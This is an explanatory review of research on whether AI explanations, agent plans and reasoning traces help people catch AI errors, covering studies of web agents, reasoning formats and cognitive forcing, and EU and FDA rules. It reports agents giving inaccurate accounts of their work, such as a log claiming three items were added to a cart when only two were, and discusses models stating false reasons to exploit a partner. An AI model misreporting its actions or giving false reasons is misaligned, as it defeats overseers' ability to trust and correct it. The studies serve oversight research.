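An explanation should matter most after a machine has defected, because the best response depends on whether the machine was retaliating, trying to exploit the player, or making a mistake. In an example from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a language model wrote that its partner's unpredictable decisions had made it too uncertain to cooperate again. Someone who read this might play more consistently to win back the model's cooperation. That would help only if the stated reason was the real one, and language models often leave out what influenced them.

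Very few experiments test whether such explanations improve cooperation. Those described here varied the partner's identity or the chance to communicate, and none compared how people responded to the same defection with and without a reason. Anwar and Georgalos came closest, because the AI could explain its earlier moves when it chatted with people before every round. Chatting before every round raised cooperation only about one percentage point more than a single chat did, but the AI so rarely defected first that it had little to explain. The firefighting robot that gave a reason for refusing to help regained more trust on one measure, but it shared the player's goal.

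A direct test could use a partner that defects at set points and gives a true reason, a false reason or no reason. The test needs false reasons because a machine with its own goals might do better by claiming to retaliate when it is exploiting the player. If people resumed cooperating equally often after true and false reasons, explanations would be making them easier to exploit.

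## Can people check a software agent by reading its plan or reasoning?

False reasons would do less harm if people could tell when an agent's account of its work is flawed. Computer-use agents, which operate a web browser or other software for someone, produce plenty of material for people to judge.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a software agent called Magentic-UI in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Suppose a parent asks it how much annual aquarium passes would save a family that visits four times a year. The agent first shows a plan, which the parent can edit. As it works, the screen adds a line of text for each action, such as opening a page, and a summary for each group of actions. The screen also shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots beside the text. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible, and finishes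 with an answer and a short account of how it got there.

### Why a long task is harder to check

A doctor who doubts a recommended insulin dose has one number to compare with one patient, but the parent has dozens of steps to check, and a mistake in any of them could make the answer wrong. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, about a third of its runs will contain an error. Checking all 20 steps at 15 seconds each would take five minutes, which may be longer than looking up the prices. If one step is wrong, a parent who checks five at random has a one in four chance of looking at it.

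An early mistake also makes later steps wrong, even though they look right. If the agent picks up the wrong ticket price, its total will be wrong even if its arithmetic is perfect. Other errors, such as never opening a page it needed, leave nothing on the screen to notice.

In practice, people check selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described their oversight as spot-checking, and a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

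### Small errors and reasonable plans

Grunde-McLaughlin's team ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

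The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking could reflect the tasks instead of the designs.

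When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Looking up the prices, multiplying by four visits and subtracting the cost of the passes is a logical way to answer the aquarium question, but an agent that guesses the child's price follows the same plan as one that finds it.

A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence of a right answer. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its plan looks sensible in 95% of its successful runs and 85% of its failed ones. Seeing a sensible plan should only raise a person's confidence from 70% to about 72%. A plan that makes no sense is more informative, and some participants did catch errors by noticing that a necessary step was missing.

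### A better interface and more confident mistakes

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

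| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants who found an error did so faster with the new interface (Hedges' g = −0.65, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples), but overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more right answers.

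People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface (0.85) than with the standard display. With the standard display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their confidence was somewhat useful for judging whether an answer was correct. That difference disappeared with the new interface, probably because a green tick marked each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong.

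These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time saved and from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, so the interface could have helped considerably or done some harm. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), and it compares only 11 judgements with 11 others. The researchers wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, and software that generated them would add its own mistakes.

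Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays. It also means not all of the 13 errors they caught with each display are evidence that reading a trace works.

### Taking part in the plan

People might be more critical of a plan if they edit it than if they only read it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early language model much weaker than current ones. The six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, were simulated, and three of the agent's plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest left everything to the agent.

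Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution, but it didn't make their trust better match the quality of the result. In some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse. Involvement was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions.

He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. One kind of flawed plan in the study shows how this could happen. The agent turned each main step of a plan into a single action, so if a step called for two currency trades, the agent might make only one. Such a step looks fine to anyone who has forgotten that rule. However, the experiment had no group that judged the agent without a plan, so it can't show that the plans caused the misplaced trust.

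### Does the format of the reasoning matter?

An agent's reasoning can be presented as a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a set of smaller questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. The reasoning traces covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers planted one error in some traces and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong.

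| Format | Noticed an error | Picked the right step | False alarms on sound traces | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 92% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 96% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller questions | 92% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 96% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 93% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
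| Direct answer | 96% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

The second column covers only people who named a particular step. Lim and colleagues conclude that plain steps best support finding errors, but the advantage was in locating errors, since people noticed them about equally often in every format. The plain format's lead over the plan format (21 of 22 against 12 of 21) is too large to put down to chance, but its lead over smaller questions (19 of 21) could be due to chance. The differences in false alarms are also uncertain, with two in 26 for plain steps and five in 24 for smaller questions.

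The preference for structure was weak, since 13 people chose the plan format as most helpful overall and 11 chose plain steps. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 people chose the plan format, 15 chose smaller questions and only four chose plain steps.

Detection rates above 90% are probably a poor guide to everyday use. Participants knew to look for errors, and the traces had about four steps. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, so a planted error could stand out against a version they had already read.

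Traces designed for readers have not clearly done better. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split solutions to school maths problems into self-contained steps and linked steps that depended on each other. Eighty people each judged two right and two wrong solutions, shown either in this format or as an ordinary trace, and could send corrections to the model. Those with the new format found it easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. When they recognised an error, their corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the other group.

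Neither difference was statistically significant, but another result was in the same direction. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format ever recognised a wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces, a difference that just missed significance. The new traces were about three times as long because self-contained steps have to repeat their context, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit.

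Other studies mostly measured how people felt about reasoning traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people one of four types of trace: raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. People rated the raw traces hardest to follow and by far the most mentally demanding, but they weren't asked to find errors. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, turned a model's reasoning into a tree that people could edit. The 16 participants reported more control, more awareness of the model's assumptions and more confidence in their final decisions. Given Grunde-McLaughlin's results, that greater confidence isn't evidence that they checked the reasoning better.

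### Do reasoning traces inform or persuade?

People may have to judge an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 each saw a different display. The d′ values here are calculated from the acceptance rates.

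| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The paper's acceptance rates don't support its description of reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, because people who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The description fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only showing arguments both for and against an answer noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and that seven-point drop could be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even the difference between d′ values of 0.16 and 0.57 is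 uncertain.

Participants' ratings of the traces are better evidence of persuasion. When participants found a raw trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they judged that answer correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, 67% of their judgements were right, mostly because they rejected the answer. Palod and colleagues note that most of these answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning that a tidy summary would remove.

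People also miss some kinds of flaws more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a study by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact explanations.

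People who missed an error in the explanation agreed with the AI and trusted it about as much as people who had read an intact one. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in explanations from six current models. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, because readers can fill in obvious steps. But a web agent's missing step might be an important one, such as the search for a child's ticket price.

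A confident tone made people less likely to report an error (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), while their stated trust stayed the same. Park and colleagues interpret this as less scrutiny. But those averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they seem to include the intact ones too. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, in which case confident wording would make people more willing to accept reasoning, but not necessarily worse at judging it.

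### From web questions to work with higher stakes

Most of these tasks were puzzles, exam problems or questions that a few web pages could answer. They had short traces and known answers, and a mistake cost participants at most a small bonus. In most of the experiments, about half the answers were wrong and people knew that their job was to judge them. Someone who uses a reliable agent every day has less reason to check its work, so the detection rates are more likely to overstate than understate how often people catch errors in routine use.

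Professionals may do better on their own projects, because they know what the result should look like. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who was checking why a coding agent had failed to build a web page. The display marked three errors in red, and from these the user worked out that the agent had finished its research but couldn't save the results without permission to write files. The readable trace helped here, but the software had already detected those errors. An ordinary trace doesn't flag when an agent guesses a price.

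Inspecting a model's output more closely doesn't always change what professionals do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers. An interface that showed the evidence for each claim lowered their trust in the model but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it, perhaps partly because they had little time to edit its answers.

Plans probably mislead people about serious work at least as much as about aquarium tickets, and for the same reason. A sensible plan for moving a company's payroll to a new system looks the same whether or not the agent has skipped a department. Expertise helps only if the expert checks the records as well as the plan.

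Timing matters more when the agent can do damage. The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second and third studies judged finished tasks, but a person who finds a mistaken payment when reviewing the trace afterward is too late to stop it. Watching the agent as it works doesn't solve this by itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they could correct them.

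## Which designs improve reliance, and do laws ask for them?

Most of the designs so far change what people see about an agent. Designers can also delay the advice until people have thought about the decision, or leave out the recommendation altogether.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision, as a checklist does in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained a swap, but in a quarter of cases it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

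When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% under forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under forcing and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore prevented a little less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. These figures imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

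Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, which was true of the full task, including choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, with gains of 21 percentage points for people who enjoy thinking and 17 for the others.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

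*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on the kind of plan a software agent produces. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt was to identify the plan's assumptions, and another was to consider what would happen if a key step changed. Participants accepted fewer flawed plans with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but they saw the what-if prompt as more helpful.

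The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduces overreliance, but neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. The what-if group accepted flawed plans most often, so part of the gap between the two prompts may come from the what-if prompt distracting people. Dropouts may also have affected the result, since 60 people finished without a prompt but only 45 with the assumptions prompt.

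### Warning people only when they rely too much

Forcing takes time even when the advice is right. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested warnings that appear only when someone seems to be relying too much. The 116 participants analyzed used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either let the drone inspect the road or checked the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while people were right at least 80% of the time in both.

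An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's reliability, but it had little effect. Participants without warnings did 15% of the inspections themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. Other participants got a warning in the storm if they kept choosing the drone. With the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share of inspections they did themselves rose from 17% to 63%. A warning sign, a sound and a cartoon face on the drone had smaller effects.

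Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the message and 60% without warnings, though accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The whole gain can come from using the drone less. If people are right 88% of the time and the drone 50%, raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 74%. The message probably didn't help anyone recognise when a particular inspection was wrong, which may be why messages about misplaced trust failed in the vehicle-selection task.

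The warning also depended on knowing when the drone had become worse than a person. Designers who can detect that moment could have the software hand the inspection over to a person instead of issuing a warning.

### Training people before they start

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees a tutorial on an AI system that finds possible lung cancers. The tutorial showed the system's typical mistakes on three scans, and half of the participants also answered questions and got feedback. Scores on a test of what the system could do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 and did not improve further with use.

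The participants then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's findings. Their advice on follow-up was right in 94 of the 140 assessments they made alone and 100 of the 140 they made with the AI. Neither the type of tutorial nor the presence of explanations changed how often they revised an assessment. Everyone took a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether training changes how people use the system.

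Trust fell among those who saw explanations, which listed features such as a nodule's size and edges. Some noticed that nodules with similar features had different cancer probabilities. Ewals and colleagues suggest the loss of trust may have been appropriate. But two radiologists had written the lists by hand, so the mismatch may come more from the explanations than from the AI.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

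In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes systems that give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this takes more effort than following a recommendation, and may best suit experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's prediction, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

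| Display | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence for all three prices, prediction hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Showing people evidence for every option made them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and they took no longer. But the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree less. If the same rates held for an agent that is right 90% of the time, people would agree with about six fewer right predictions in every 100 cases and only two fewer wrong ones. Even if rejecting a wrong prediction always counted as a gain, the design would be worthwhile only with an agent that is wrong more than about 24% of the time. If following a wrong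 prediction did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold would fall to about 3%.

The evidence also comes from the same model as the prediction, so it can be just as wrong. For one house, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price when the right answer was high, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up study chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In it, 375 people estimated the chance that someone earned more than the median income. Lower scores were better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. People who could open the evidence with two buttons scored 0.230, while those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173 and were about ten seconds faster per case. The differences in score could be due to chance, since each person judged only four cases. Only 63% of the people with buttons opened evidence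 in every case, whereas Le's display showed some evidence by default.

Doctors in a more recent experiment did best with a single recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five experts had rated the possible treatments.

| AI advice | Best treatments chosen | Expected if doctors always followed the advice |
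|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Showing doctors a single recommended treatment worked significantly better than showing them treatments to avoid, but no type of advice was significantly better than none. Doctors chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% when they had no AI advice, and they were about as likely to choose it when the recommendation was poor. They were more selective about choosing neighbouring treatments, which used slightly different amounts of fluid or vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these were often better than the recommended treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the case, but this explanation is tentative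 because only seven doctors wrote that AI advice had this effect.

The wording of advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians chose between medical help and the police for mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged a description of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as without AI. However, advice that is easier to ignore may help less when it is right.

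### A dose recommender, feature by feature

Suppose the insulin system recommends eight units. The screen shows the patient's weight and last three blood-sugar readings beside the dose, with the source of each. It also notes that a recent kidney test is missing. A warning appears because the patient weighs over 150 kilograms, and the system got one dose in four wrong for such patients last year. The next day, the doctor sees the patient's new readings beside the dose.

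| Feature | Closest finding | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Readings used | Convoy operators caught more errors when they could compare the agent's reason with their own messages | Tested in another task, but explanations made no clear difference to doctors' doses |
| Missing data | Readers often overlooked missing steps in AI explanations | Only plausible |
| Warning about weak spots | Describing an AI's failures improved accuracy, and warnings changed how people used the drone | Tested in other tasks |
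| Later outcomes | People did better with explanations in experiments that gave feedback | Only plausible, because no experiment assigned feedback at random |

Developers may be able to find an AI's weak spots by testing it on past records. When Sivaraman's team applied their AI to 6,928 past patients, its treatments were associated with better outcomes overall than the doctors' own. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

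The system could ask doctors to choose a dose before seeing its own, but only when it shows a warning. Suppose ten of its 100 doses are wrong, and six of those are among the 15 with warnings. If choosing first takes 30 seconds, it would take 50 minutes for all 100 patients but seven and a half minutes for the 15 with warnings. Those 15 include six of the ten errors. But doctors may then miss more of the other four if they take the absence of a warning as reassurance, as vehicle operators did with high-confidence labels.

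### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, along with some safety-related AI in regulated products. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain the output.

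Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These two articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

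Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the listed uses but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient harmed by a wrong insulin dose would therefore generally have no right to an explanation under this article.

These articles require information and the means to understand it. Article 14 comes closest to requiring performance, because oversight has to be effective, but it doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a doctor can know about the bias and still not know which dose is wrong. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found that some explanations may give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to overreliance.

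IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, lower levels involve manuals and training material. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it just did something or what it would do in another situation. An assessor can check whether a robot provides these answers, but the robot could reach a high level even if its users accepted every mistake it made.

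In the United States, transparency can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption does not depend on whether clinicians actually review that basis or catch errors as a result.

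The FDA comes closer to asking for demonstrated performance from the software it does regulate. Its human factors guidance recommends testing critical tasks with representative users. In 2021, the FDA and regulators in Canada and the United Kingdom also published principles advising developers to focus on how well the person and AI perform together. Neither document sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must reject wrong advice.

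A rule could require developers to report how often typical users accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If doctors reject about 80% of wrong doses, measuring that rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 independent decisions about wrong doses. A trial that large is possible, and unlike a check of the instructions, it would reveal a display that makes doctors worse at catching errors.

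### Reasons for transparency that do not depend on reliance

Miller points out that explanations have uses beyond helping people decide, such as verification and regulation. They can also help people challenge decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who couldn't get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such customers are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, describing how different personal data would have changed the outcome. Even if this never improves the company's decisions, it may show the customer that a debt on file belongs to someone else.

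Transparency also helps investigators. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Data from the car showed that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, such as from vehicle to bicycle. With each change, the software discarded her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Engineers learned from this information what to fix, though nobody could have used it in time to prevent the crash.

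These uses require faithful explanations, unlike checking a dose. A court or an investigator needs to know what happened, and a plausible reason that played no part in a recommendation would mislead them. Records made at the time are therefore safer evidence than an account a language model writes afterwards.

Records can also help to assign responsibility. The safety driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers' complacency. For the insulin system, a log could show whether a nurse mistyped the weight, the software misread it, or the doctor overlooked a warning. Even if the doctor overlooked a warning, the log wouldn't show that the doctor was to blame. If most doctors miss the same warning in tests, much of the responsibility lies with those who designed the display and those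 who approved it.
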